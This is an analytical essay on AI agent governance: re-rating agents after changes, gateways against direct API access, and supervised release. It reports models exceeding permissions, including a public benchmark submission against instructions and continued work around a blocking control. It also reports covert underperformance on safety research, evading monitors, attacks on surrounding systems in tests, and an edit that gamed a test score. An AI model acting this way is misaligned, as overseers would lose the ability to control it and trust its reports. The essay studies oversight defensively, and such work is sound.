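These changes are easy to miss because different people know the relevant facts. An engineer who adds a connector may not know what the reviewer assumed when rating the agent, and the reviewer may never hear about the connector. Stanford University IT advises departments to document an agent's configuration, permissions, data sources and review steps. A company could tie the rating to that document, so that the rating lapses when the running system no longer matches the document.

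A self-modifying agent can create such a mismatch several times a day. A company could instead rate the agent on its external limits, such as its credentials and network access. That works only if the agent cannot edit those limits and they would hold against the most capable version it might produce.

The following changes should lead an organisation to rate a system again:

- **A different model or version.** This includes further training, and an update that a vendor makes under the same product name.
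- **A new tool, data source or credential.** Widening an existing credential counts too, even if another team did it for another purpose.
- **More freedom to act.** Examples are moving from reading to writing, or removing a person's approval.
- **Memory, or contact with other agents.** Either can let work continue or spread beyond the task that somebody approved.
- **A higher limit on time, computing power or the number of copies.** Doubling a limit may be harmless, but an overnight run needs a fresh look if people previously checked the agent every hour.
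- **A changed scaffold or missing safeguard.** Switching off filters for a test belongs here.
- **Access to its own controls.** These include the agent's instructions, permissions and logs, and the tests that people use to judge it.
- **New users or a new purpose.** An agent that staff found harmless may meet hostile requests once the public can use it.
- **Misbehaviour or a near miss.** An agent that tried to exceed its permissions and failed has still given evidence about what it might try next.
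- **News from outside.** A newly discovered way round a safeguard can raise the risk of an unchanged system. So can a change in the rules. Anthropic put out five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and one of them revised a weapons threshold.

After many of these changes, someone who knows the system can re-rate it without a full review. They can compare the new configuration with the old one in a few minutes and record that the level has not changed. If staff had to wait a month each time they added a connector, they would probably stop reporting new ones.

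### Fixed points in a model's life

A list of events works only if somebody notices them. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, propose that developers also assign tiers at set points in a model's life. Their memo came out of a meeting of experts from government, companies, universities and civil society that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative convened. It sets out roughly five stages:

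1. **Before pretraining**, the first long phase of training, the developer forecasts the model's abilities from its computing power, data and design. The forecast gives the model a preliminary tier. Protection against theft starts at once, and the developer plans the safeguards it will need later.
2. **During pretraining**, it tests partly trained versions to see whether the forecast was too low.
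3. **After pretraining**, it measures what the base model can do, and considers how later training and outside conditions could add to the risk.
4. **During and after post-training**, when developers add skills and teach the model to refuse requests, it tests the model again and decides whether release is acceptable.
5. **After release**, it reassesses the model if attackers become more dangerous or if new scaffolds and techniques make the model more capable.

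The tiers classify systems by expected harm, preferably expressed as a probability and a severity. For example, a 1 per cent chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5 per cent chance unacceptable. Each boundary has a safety buffer to allow for measurement error. If the limit is 5 per cent and the estimate could be wrong by 2 percentage points, a system estimated at 4 per cent would go into the higher tier. Buffers shrink as measurement improves, but they should be larger at the higher tiers, where a developer needs stronger evidence to reduce them.

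The preliminary tier is the most useful part of the proposal. OpenAI's research model caused damage during a test of its abilities, so a rating based on the test result would have come too late. A preliminary tier based on a forecast could have determined how securely OpenAI had to run the test.

Caputo and colleagues also suggest that when somebody invents a better scaffold, developers could group old models with similar computing power and data, then test one from each group. This would save a lot of work if similar models respond alike, but the memo doesn't establish that they do.

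The memo says that estimates for some dangers, such as loss of control, may be too uncertain to use, and recommends scenarios or capability tests instead. It also says that reasoning models have made it harder to predict a model's final abilities from the inputs to training. The scheme has no separate stage for the start of internal use. A developer adopting it would need to add one, because staff may rely on a model for weeks before release.

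### False alarms and misses

If a company raises a level without need, it pays for safeguards and loses time. If it fails to raise one that it should have raised, it risks the harm that the safeguards would have prevented. Let *p* be the chance that a system belongs at the higher level, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Raising the level is worthwhile if *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or

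*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should move the model to the higher level once the chance that it belongs there passes 1 per cent, which is the reasoning behind "cannot rule out". If the two errors would be about equally bad, as they might be for an agent that sorts meeting notes, it makes sense to wait until the higher level is more likely than not.

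Nobody knows *M* for a catastrophe, and a company that treated it as limitless would put every model at the top level. False alarms also do harm. OpenAI acknowledged that limiting Astra's hacking abilities would stop some agencies and businesses from using them to repair their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The August restrictions also delayed safety research, although OpenAI moved that work to its more secure environments first.

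The two costs also fall on different companies. OpenAI pays for its own monitoring and puts up with the delays, while Hugging Face had to deal with the break-in. A company that considers only its own costs will tend to set *M* too low and act too late.

Keeping the first response short makes false alarms less disruptive. When OpenAI's monitoring produces one of its most serious alerts, responders have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they cannot. The burden of proof is the same as in the Astra case, but a mistake loses an afternoon's work instead of weeks. A company could treat a suspicious test result the same way, by temporarily raising the model's level and setting a date by which someone must confirm or remove the higher level.

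### When a level may come down

A permission rating can come down as soon as the permission is removed. For example, if a company revokes its billing agent's right to deploy code, the agent can return to its former level once an administrator confirms that no old credentials still work.

Capability ratings should fall much less often, because models don't usually lose abilities. The main reason to lower one is that the original evidence was wrong. If Astra had failed on the recent V8 flaws after its perfect score on the older ones, OpenAI would have had good reason to suspect that the model had memorised the answers.

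Whether better safeguards justify moving a model to a lower level is more disputed. Caputo and colleagues would allow it, since their tiers measure the harm that remains after safeguards are applied. OpenAI keeps Astra at Critical and treats safeguards as conditions for using it. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August because the new requirements were in place, and did not declare the model less capable. OpenAI's method is safer for rating ability, because people can still see what would happen if the safeguards failed. The Oxford memo partly supports this point. Under its approach, an extremely capable system may belong in an unacceptable tier, whatever safeguards its developer adds, if attackers can remove them.

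Good behaviour in tests is less reassuring when a model is better at hiding misconduct, even if it has shown little inclination to misbehave unprompted. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack surrounding systems in 56 per cent of runs of a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, while Astra never did. Astra also drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it could underperform on tests undetected when OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors.

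Lowering a model's level should therefore be harder than raising it. Any engineer who sees something worrying could be allowed to raise the level for a few days, while lowering it would need new evidence and the agreement of someone outside the team that wants to use the model. Stanford University IT recommends starting an agent on low-risk data, with limited scope and human approval, and the same kind of trial would suit a model whose level is being lowered. A company might remove one restriction from its billing agent and watch a month of repairs before deciding about the next.

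## The case for denying direct access to models that can change systems

A month's trial of an agent is of little use if the agent changes during the month. Usually people make the changes and can tell a reviewer about them. But an agent with write access to its own instructions or permission settings can change itself between reviews, without anyone deciding that it should. One response is to deny staff direct API access to such models, so that they can use them only through a managed application or gateway.

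The case for this rule has five premises:

1. A safety level describes the system that somebody assessed.
2. A model that can alter itself or its surroundings can make that level wrong.
3. With direct API access, every caller chooses the tools and credentials, so no single point sees the change or limits it.
4. Nobody can undo some of these changes.
5. Errors in one model can pass into its successors.

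Some of these premises hold only in part, and others support a narrower rule than a ban on direct access.

### How a model can outgrow its rating

Every rating describes the system as assessed, but some ratings remain valid through more changes than others. OpenAI tests a model's abilities with the best scaffolds available, so its capability ratings already allow for considerable scaffold improvements. An agent that finds a better way to view files will probably stay within its rating. A permission rating remains valid through even more changes, provided the agent cannot change its permissions. A safety case tolerates the least change, because one false assumption can invalidate it.

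A small change can also invalidate findings about a model's behaviour. Gupta and colleagues' results for Gemma 3 27B suggest that an agent might make about eight times as many unsafe tool calls if it shortened its instructions by cutting the safety reminders, even if it had no harmful purpose and became no more capable.

Most edits will be as mundane as those in the Darwin Gödel Machine, but a self-modifying agent makes many of them, and a small risk per edit adds up. If each edit has a chance *q* of making the rating wrong, and the edits are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* edits does so is

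1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

Suppose *q*, the chance that a single change to the scaffold invalidates the rating, is one in a thousand. An engineer who makes 20 changes a year has about a 2 per cent chance of invalidating the rating that year. An agent that makes 20 changes a day has about a 63 per cent chance of invalidating it within 50 days, after 1,000 changes.

This calculation doesn't depend on who makes the edits, so a hurried team of engineers could do as badly if nobody reviewed its work. But self-modifying agents have an extra problem because they tend to build on edits that raise a score, and an edit can do that by defeating the purpose of the test, as happened in a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. Such an edit is especially likely to mislead people who rely on similar scores to set the rating.

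### What each point of control can see

Suppose 200 engineers each call a model from their own script. To find out which scripts could change access rights, a security team must read all 200 and look up every credential they use, then check again whenever somebody edits one. With a gateway, the team reads one list. The premise that the change isn't visible from any single point is therefore plausible for a large organisation, but much less so for a firm with three engineers who review each other's scripts.

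The vendor can also limit what a model does. When OpenAI serves Astra to customers, it checks for actions that the model may be taking without authority. If this safeguard pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, the company's coding tool, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before the task continues. In the API, the task stops, so direct access can be stricter in this respect. OpenAI does not explain the difference, but a caller's own program may have no way to ask a person for review. However, the vendor sees only the text that passes between the program and the model, which may not show how much a credential gives access to.

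The systems that an agent acts on can also impose limits. If a code repository requires a second person to approve every change, that rule applies to every script and application. A company that protected all its important systems this way would gain less from a gateway. But it would have to protect every one of them correctly, and one overlooked token was enough to destroy PocketOS's database.

Some gateways only pass text between the caller and the model, while the caller's own program runs the tools. Such a gateway can log no more of the agent's actions than the vendor can. The argument works only if the gateway runs the tool calls itself, with credentials that the caller never holds.

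### Changes that nobody can undo

A team can reverse most edits to a scaffold in minutes if it keeps the code under version control, which stores every earlier version. A developer can restore old weights if it has kept a copy. Neither step reverses what the agent did in the meantime. After a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, owners can replace stolen credentials but cannot delete an intruder's copy of their private data.

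Losing logs is worse than losing most other files, because people need logs to find out which changes to undo. An agent might destroy them without being hostile, for example by deleting old logs to free disk space.

Repairs also take longer if people are slow to notice a problem. If an agent makes 20 edits a day and nobody notices a problem for a month, there are about 600 edits to check. Even a company that looks for faults can miss one for much longer, as Anthropic did with the eleven-month gap in its filter, although nothing suggests that a model caused that gap.

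Stanford University IT recommends rate limits, batching and rollback plans. A rate limit leaves fewer changes to check, and a rollback plan makes those changes easier to reverse. A company can have both without a gateway. The risk of permanent damage is therefore largely a reason to keep good backups where the agent cannot write, whether staff reach the model directly or through a gateway.

### Errors that pass into later models

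A misaligned or compromised model that does AI research could poison its successor's training data. Charnock and colleagues warn that it could also manipulate safety research or insert exploitable flaws into code. Developers already use models for work close to the training of new ones. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that its researchers used Codex "to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases".

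This premise is supported mostly by reasoning about what such access would allow. The closest observed case is probably GPT-6 Astra's covert underperformance on safety research. A model that does poor work on its successor's safeguards can weaken the successor without altering training data or exceeding its permissions.

A flawed training example does the same damage whether the model wrote it in a managed application or for a researcher's script. But a gateway reliably records which model wrote which examples. OpenAI hopes to trace a misaligned model's work, which would be difficult if researchers kept their own records or none. The danger to successor models is a good reason to keep central records and withhold write access to training pipelines, but a much weaker reason to deny direct access for other work.

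### Weights, scaffold and surroundings

The argument is much stronger for some kinds of self-modification than for others.

| What the model changes | Whether direct API access is enough | How easily people can find and reverse the change | Case for denying direct access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its weights | No, it also needs a way to train or overwrite them | Hard to find; easy to reverse if someone kept the old weights | Weak for buyers; for developers, mainly a reason to withhold write access |
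| Its scaffold | Yes | Easy under version control | Weak, unless the scaffold includes permission settings |
| The systems around it | Yes, if the caller's credentials reach them | Hard, especially if the change affects logs or reviews | Strong |

A buyer that calls a vendor's model through an API cannot overwrite the model's weights, although some vendors sell a service for further training. Inside a developer, a researcher may also be able to call a model without being able to change its weights. Self-modification could do the most damage, since a fault could reach every later model, but a company can address this risk by withholding write access from agents. If it does, a ban on direct calls adds little protection.

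The argument is weakest for changes to the scaffold. Direct access makes these changes easier than any other kind, since the Darwin Gödel Machine needed only ordinary APIs. But an agent that improves its scaffold and keeps the same narrow credentials can't reach anything new. For current models, the gain in programming skill would probably also be small. A ban on direct access would prevent such experiments even in a sealed sandbox, where they do little harm.

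The argument is strongest for the systems around a model. An engineer's script usually runs with the engineer's credentials, which may give it access to the code repository, the access-control system and the logs. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), OpenAI's internal coding agents can access some company systems and inspect the documentation and code behind safeguards. If an engineer gave such an agent write access to that code, the agent could weaken a safeguard while fixing an unrelated fault, making everyone who relied on that safeguard less safe.

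### What restricted access consists of

One of the riskiest jobs a company could give an agent is maintaining the platform on which the company's other agents run, because almost every file the agent edits is part of some agent's scaffold or surroundings.

Staff would reach the agent only through a gateway that runs its tool calls. An engineer could ask for any repair but could not add a tool.

The gateway's credentials should be narrow and short-lived. It might issue a token that opens one repository for 15 minutes, so a token stolen after the nightly job would no longer work. A short life does not protect against a fast mistake, though, such as the one that lost PocketOS its database in nine seconds.

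Each agent also needs its own identity, separate from any person's. Stanford University IT advises departments to record what changed, when, and which agent identity changed it. If two agents share an account, or an agent uses an engineer's, nobody can be sure afterwards who did what. A separate account also lets the company block the agent without blocking the engineer.

The agent's account has no write access to weights, training pipelines or logs. Logs go to a store that accepts new entries but not edits. The same restriction should cover the agent's own instructions, permissions and tests, so the company keeps them in a repository the agent cannot change. The agent can still suggest a better instruction, but a person has to enter it.

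A person must also approve deployments and changes to permissions. Stanford University IT adds external messages, publishing, spending, deletions and updates to official records to that list. Permission changes deserve the most careful review because hurriedly approving a broad permission may let through every later change it covers, not just one faulty deployment.

Finally, the company needs a tested way to stop the agent. OpenAI's research infrastructure has a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. If that system goes down, the models' output also stops. This protects against an agent disabling the system, by accident or on purpose, but it also means that any fault in the system can interrupt research.

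Thirty-five seconds is nearly four times as long as PocketOS's deletion took, and somebody has to notice the problem first, so a stop switch is useful mainly against harm that builds up over minutes or hours. The company could test the switch by starting a harmless job that launches several copies of the agent, pressing the switch, and checking that every copy has stopped and every token has expired. Stanford University IT also suggests acceptance tests such as "no permission changes" and "no writing outside folder X", which the company could repeat whenever the gateway changes.

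These measures depend on the gateway being secure, and attackers have good reason to target it because it holds so many credentials. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, of METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems for agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In the example here, the company would also have to deny the agent access to the gateway's own code, because otherwise the agent could alter the system that mediates its access.

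### OpenAI's restrictions on internal work with Astra

OpenAI imposed some of these limits on itself in August 2026, once it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability. It had begun restricting access some weeks earlier. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools able to reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then decided case by case which of the affected work could resume. In July it also disclosed, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), that it had paused and then partly restored staff access to a model built for long tasks.

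On 7 August, OpenAI announced isolated testing environments, sandboxes for running code, and stronger protection and encryption of the weights, alongside the limits on network and tool access, the pause on non-compliant work and the compulsory monitoring. It also promised to recommend security controls to outside organisations that ran riskier tests for it.

By 18 August, it had turned these controls into more detailed requirements:

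- Code written by a model has to run in a stronger sandbox. So does other software that a model's output could compromise.
- Riskier work runs under tighter network isolation. An intruder who takes over one workload or supporting service should not thereby gain access to the internet or to another internal network.
- Accounts have fewer standing privileges, meaning rights that an account keeps all the time, whether or not it is using them. OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable.

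The strictest requirements applied to all work with Astra and to hacking-related work with any model. Some of Astra's training and tests already met them, but many workloads were still on hold.

These rules concern the environment in which a model runs and do not ban direct calls to it. A researcher with an approved environment could presumably still write a program and choose tools within the limits. OpenAI did not mention separate identities for agents or human approval for permission changes in either announcement, but it may use both.

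OpenAI said it was concerned about hacking ability and the security of its research systems, and did not mention self-modification. Its restrictions would still make it harder for a model to change its surroundings, because an agent in a properly isolated environment cannot reach the company's access-control system. They would do much less to stop an agent from changing a scaffold in its own sandbox, which is reasonable because the case for restriction is also weakest there.

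### Mythos Preview, Argon and outside access

In 2026, developers also limited which outsiders could use some of their strongest models. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would offer Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. The launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access.

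Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reports the company's claim that the software industry needed time to prepare. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

Anthropic limited which organisations could use Mythos Preview, but those it admitted could call the model directly through the Claude API or the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A partner could therefore have built a self-modifying agent around the model, unless its contract forbade this. Anthropic's public description of the programme contains no such condition.

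Google took a similar approach with Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company withheld the model from the public for the time being. Google first gave access to vetted defenders in its Fairwind Program, which serves organisations such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* explains that it started with them because the abilities that help defenders find and fix flaws could be an equally powerful threat "in the wrong hands".

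*Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that vetted defenders could use Argon without its usual guardrails. Google planned to extend access next to paying API customers and AI Ultra subscribers, according to *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026). Direct access was therefore part of the first stage of a wider release.

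Google gave the first users fewer guardrails. This makes sense as protection against misuse, since a hospital's security team is unlikely to attack hospitals. It would have been an odd choice if Google had been worried mainly about self-modification, because the team's good intentions do not prevent its agent from changing something while nobody is watching. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers trusted access and loss of control as separate topics. On loss of control, Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although models were automating some parts of it with people still involved.

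OpenAI drew the same distinction, between malicious users and unauthorised action by the model itself, when it prepared to release Astra. It planned to offer the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers, then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. This addresses the danger from malicious users. OpenAI relies on training and monitoring to deal with unauthorised action by the model, which is a danger during internal development as well as after release. Selecting customers carefully does little to prevent such action, which is the danger that matters for self-modification.

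### Whether any policy bans direct access

No published policy appears to name self-modifying models as a class and bar them from direct access. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has related thresholds for self-improvement, but it calls for safeguards when a model reaches them, not a ban on direct access. The thresholds also measure the ability to automate AI research, which requires great skill. Even a mediocre model can rewrite its own permissions if somebody gives it the wrong credential.

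OpenAI's latest overview of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), does not single out self-modifying models either. It groups the company's measures by stage: sandboxing models during research, testing their alignment and monitoring them closely during internal use, and guarding against misuse and misalignment after release. Google and Anthropic rely on approvals and written arguments, and Stanford University IT's advice on permission changes covers all agents, regardless of capability.

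Charnock and colleagues give self-modification of weights as an example of a prohibited use. This example comes closest to naming the class, but it does not show that any company has such a ban, and it does not cover changes to the model's scaffold or surroundings. Companies may have stricter internal rules that they have not published.

A ban covering all self-modifying models would be hard to write. Almost any good coding model can edit its scaffold, but only if somebody gives it write access. A list of self-modifying models would therefore either include nearly every coding model or depend on how each team had set up its agent.

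A rule about credentials avoids this difficulty. It might bar any agent from holding a credential that lets it change its own instructions, permissions, tests or logs, or the access rights of the people who review its work. A billing agent would comply if it read its settings from a repository it cannot write to. The company could check compliance the same way whether an agent runs behind a gateway or from an engineer's script.

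## The case for wider access under supervision

A ban on direct access to every model that can change systems would cover nearly every coding model, whereas a rule about credentials affects few agents. The case against such a ban is that it would halt a large part of current software work and hide faults, since some kinds of misbehaviour appear only when an agent does long, realistic jobs. On this view, a company should let a few people use the model, watch it closely, withdraw it if something goes wrong, and widen access once the fixes prove reliable. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment.

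### What limited use revealed at OpenAI

OpenAI's best example is the model it designed to work alone for very long periods, which it paused and partly restored before July 2026. In the spring, the company announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI gave the model to staff for limited, monitored use.

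The model then exceeded its permissions in ways that the company's existing tests had not caught. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one job, it worked on a public benchmark that ranks entrants by how few steps they need to train a small language model. OpenAI had told it to post its results only in the company's internal chat, but it followed the benchmark's instructions to submit work publicly, despite a restriction on outside access. In another job, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and continued after a control had stopped it, telling the user openly what it was doing.

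The public submission hurt nobody, but OpenAI could not take it back. Although the company closed it quickly, other participants had already seen the method, and six successive record-setting entries cite it, including one produced by Claude Opus 4.7.

OpenAI paused access and made four changes:

- It turned the failures into new tests, and found that a model that did better on them also behaved more safely in use.
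- It trained the model to remember its instructions, because its models had become worse at this over long jobs.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole course of a job, not only single actions, and can pause the work until the user has looked at it.
- It gave users a better view of what the model had done and when the monitor had stepped in.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards and was adjusting them to interrupt legitimate work less often.

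This is reasonably good evidence that OpenAI's tests were inadequate, but weaker evidence that only real use could have revealed this. OpenAI describes the benchmark job as an internal evaluation, and the private solutions also belonged to an evaluation. The faults seem to have surfaced because the jobs were long and the environment was realistic. A company could reproduce some of these conditions in a sealed copy of its systems, without giving staff wider access. It could not reproduce all of them, because few testers would think to give a model two sets of conflicting instructions about where to publish.

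Supervision probably mattered more than whether the work counted as a test or as use. OpenAI was monitoring the long-running model and stopped the work. The day after it published this account, the company disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident, which began in a test that its monitoring did not cover.

### Whether repairs reach the cause

Critics of gradual release think it exposes the outside world to faults too early. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, told Fortune (2025) that harmful behaviour may reach the real world before a developer has fully dealt with it. The public benchmark entry was a mild example of this.

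The blogger Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing a candid account, but he thinks the company fixed the symptoms rather than the cause. In his view, the model put finishing its task above its restrictions and above what the user plainly wanted. Better memory for instructions may help a little, but he doubts that forgetting was the real problem. The private-solutions case supports him, since a model that explains that it is working around a control has not forgotten the control.

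Monitoring has the same limit, because it catches attempts without removing the inclination to make them. If a developer repairs each fault as it appears, a more capable model will find ways to misbehave that nobody anticipated. Mowshowitz compares this to "sitting on a time bomb". He considers it plausible that OpenAI should have abandoned the training run and started again, since further correction might teach the model to hide its misbehaviour, but he concedes that this currently looks like an unreasonably high bar.

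OpenAI's July account answers only part of this. It mentions steps to reduce the model's tendency to act without permission, such as the memory training, but it reports only how much the safeguards caught, not how often the retrained model still tried to act without permission.

OpenAI replied more fully in September, when it described its preparations for releasing Astra. It accepted the principle behind the criticism, writing that monitoring "cannot replace good alignment" as models improve and that it wants future models never to trigger the safeguards. It changed Astra's training at several points, from the first phase to more careful grading during reinforcement learning, and then tested whether the model was inclined to get around restrictions. In one test, an automatic reviewer had just refused an action, and the model could stop, look for a safer way, or try to get past the refusal.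 Astra never tried to get past it. In another test, which OpenAI modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Astra did not try to attack surrounding systems.

That is more than patching, at least for the kinds of misbehaviour OpenAI already knew about. But the company built the second test from a known incident, so a clean result is weak evidence about kinds it had not yet seen. OpenAI later found that Astra covertly did worse work when the task was safety research, so a model can evidently give up one form of misconduct and still engage in another.

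Mowshowitz's criticism may not support denying direct access. A gateway also controls the model's surroundings without changing its inclinations. If the cause really is untouched, his argument is a reason not to use the model for long autonomous work at all, whether directly or through a gateway.

### How many models can modify systems

A ban on models that can modify systems would affect a large amount of current work. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports from Anthropic's amended share prospectus that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September 2026. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed, on average, more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

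The amount of code written is a poor measure of useful work, and these figures need careful reading. The Decoder reported earlier in the year that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code entering Anthropic's production systems, and that the company's leaders reached 90 per cent by including scripts and experiments. It also reported an eightfold increase in code per engineer for the second quarter. A jump from 8 to 45 in one quarter is large enough that the two figures may measure different things. Still, Claude's share of the code is high however it is counted.

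In January, Boris Cherny of Anthropic said he had submitted 22 sets of code changes on one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude (Fortune, 2026). That is about 20 minutes for each set in an eight-hour day, including deciding what to ask for. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that the company's agents can also run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. Coding agents are spreading beyond AI companies too. According to Anthropic, the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that show signs of them has more than doubled since late 2025.

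How much a ban would stop depends on how the company defines the class.

| Who falls under the ban | What work it would stop |
|---|---|
| Any model that can write working code | Nearly all programming with AI, including drafts that a person checks |
| Any agent whose credentials let it change a shared system | Merging, deploying and administering by agents, but not drafting in a private copy |
| Any agent that can change its own controls, or those of the people who check it | Upkeep of permissions, logs and agent platforms; at AI developers, also some research |

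Anthropic's 90 per cent figure shows how broad the first definition is, but not how many of the agents it covers could change a shared system, because Claude may write a change that a person then merges. An engineer whose agent only drafts could work through a gateway with the same tools and hardly notice the difference. The claim that a ban would stop most software work is therefore true if the company shuts off the models or forbids direct access without a good alternative, but it is much less convincing if the gateway works well.

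The last definition makes the restriction workable for most buyers. Few of their agents need to edit their own permissions, and a company can assign those few to a platform team. But the restriction then limits permissions instead of banning direct access to a kind of model.

It is harder to apply to AI developers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes ways to track how much AI research AI does itself and how well people oversee it. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports the company's first results. In August 2026 Claude "led" about 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. This means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

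The estimate depends on Claude's judgement of its own role. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July records and grouped them, Claude investigated how staff carried them out, and a separate Claude evaluator rated the degree of automation. Even if the true share is half as large, some of this research must touch the code that trains or tests later models, which is the work the narrow definition covers. The published figures do not show how much of the research does so.

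A developer also has a strong commercial reason to let that work go on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not get AI to build AI. But the company does not expect to be able to use Claude safely to build successive generations of models with full autonomy and no meaningful human oversight, according to a statement quoted by Europa Press. It is considering a change to its scaling policy that would keep people in charge of that development. Most of its agents' daily work falls between drafting code and building a successor alone, and the company relies on supervision for that work.

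### What supervision amounts to at that scale

People do very little of this supervision by watching agents directly. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026. A system that checks actions before they happen blocked about 0.002 per cent of them, or roughly 20,000. A second system reads finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer review, of which only the 50 or so most urgent go to people.

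People therefore read about one in 2,000 of the transcripts that the second system flags, which may be enough if the machines rank them well. The low rate of blocking could mean that the agents rarely try anything dangerous, or that the system rarely recognises it when they do.

Someone who favours gateways could fairly question whether access at this scale is still supervised, but a gateway carrying this much traffic would have the same problem. If it had required human approval for just one action in 10,000, Anthropic's staff would have had to give 100,000 approvals in August. A gateway's real advantage at this scale is that it withholds credentials, which requires no human review.

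### What the restrictions cost OpenAI

In August 2026, OpenAI gave the most detailed public account so far of the burden of tightening control over a developer's own models. It reported that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, put its largest planned run on hold, and delayed many other workloads until engineers had moved them to more secure environments. The company described "great cost and delays to frontier research".

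By the start of September it had restarted the large run but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It has not published the financial cost or the number of workloads it suspended.

Monitoring requires continuing computing power, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20 per cent of the inference compute being monitored. Inference compute is the computing power a model uses when it runs, as opposed to when its weights are updated. For every 1,000 hours of computing an agent spends on monitored work, the monitors would need about 200 more. The figure varies a lot between workloads, and OpenAI does not say what share of its total computing it applies to.

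These numbers often support the case for wider access less than they seem to. None of them measures the effect of forbidding direct calls. The pauses came from a decision to rebuild insecure environments, which a company would have to do once it found them insecure, whether or not it allowed direct calls. The 20 per cent is the overhead of supervision, so wide access under close monitoring would incur it too. A complete stop of two weeks would idle as much computing as a 20 per cent overhead uses in ten weeks. The overhead would continue after that, although the work would continue too.

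Supervision also interrupts legitimate work. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop tasks such as defensive security work, long agent runs and jobs with no obvious connection to hacking. API customers are affected more because the monitor stops their tasks outright.

The August account shows that delay affects good work as well as bad. A company that stops every agent able to change a system also stops the agents repairing its sandboxes. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. A broad ban would interfere with that plan, but restricting particular credentials would leave most of it intact.

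### Staff who turn to unapproved tools

Restrictions can also push staff towards tools the company does not monitor. An engineer who loses direct access to an approved model might open a personal account with another vendor and paste the code in there. The company would then have no log of the use and no control over the settings, and it might not know that this had happened.

Unapproved use is common. Lenovo surveyed 6,000 full-time employees and found that between a fifth and a third used AI outside the control of their IT departments, according to Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*. HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* reports that the respondents worked in 12 countries for organisations with at least 1,000 staff, and answered in December 2025 and January 2026.

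Other surveys give higher figures. IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026) reports that the security firm BlackFog found that 49 per cent of 2,000 employees in Britain and the United States used AI tools their employer had not approved. Of those, 58 per cent relied on free versions. Sapio Research carried out the survey in November 2025, according to Rowe's *Risks of ‘Shadow AI’*. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* reports that 59 per cent of more than 1,000 American employees in a Cybernews survey used unapproved tools, and that 93 per cent of executives and senior managers did.

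Differences in wording probably explain much of the range from a fifth to 59 per cent, since using AI "outside IT governance" is not the same as using a tool without formal approval. BlackFog also sells protection against data leaks, so it benefits from alarming results. More importantly, none of the three surveys followed a company before and after a restriction, so they show that unapproved use is widespread but not that bans cause it.

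TechIntelPro's *Shadow AI Risks Rise* (2026) reports that 63 per cent of BlackFog's respondents thought it acceptable to use AI tools without IT oversight if no approved option existed. Lenovo's results are consistent with this, as many of its respondents said their employers supplied no tools or no training. Both suggest that a company should offer a good approved way to use AI before it blocks another. A gateway that meets employees' needs would count as an approved way, so these results are a reason not to impose a bare ban, but hardly a reason to hand out API keys.

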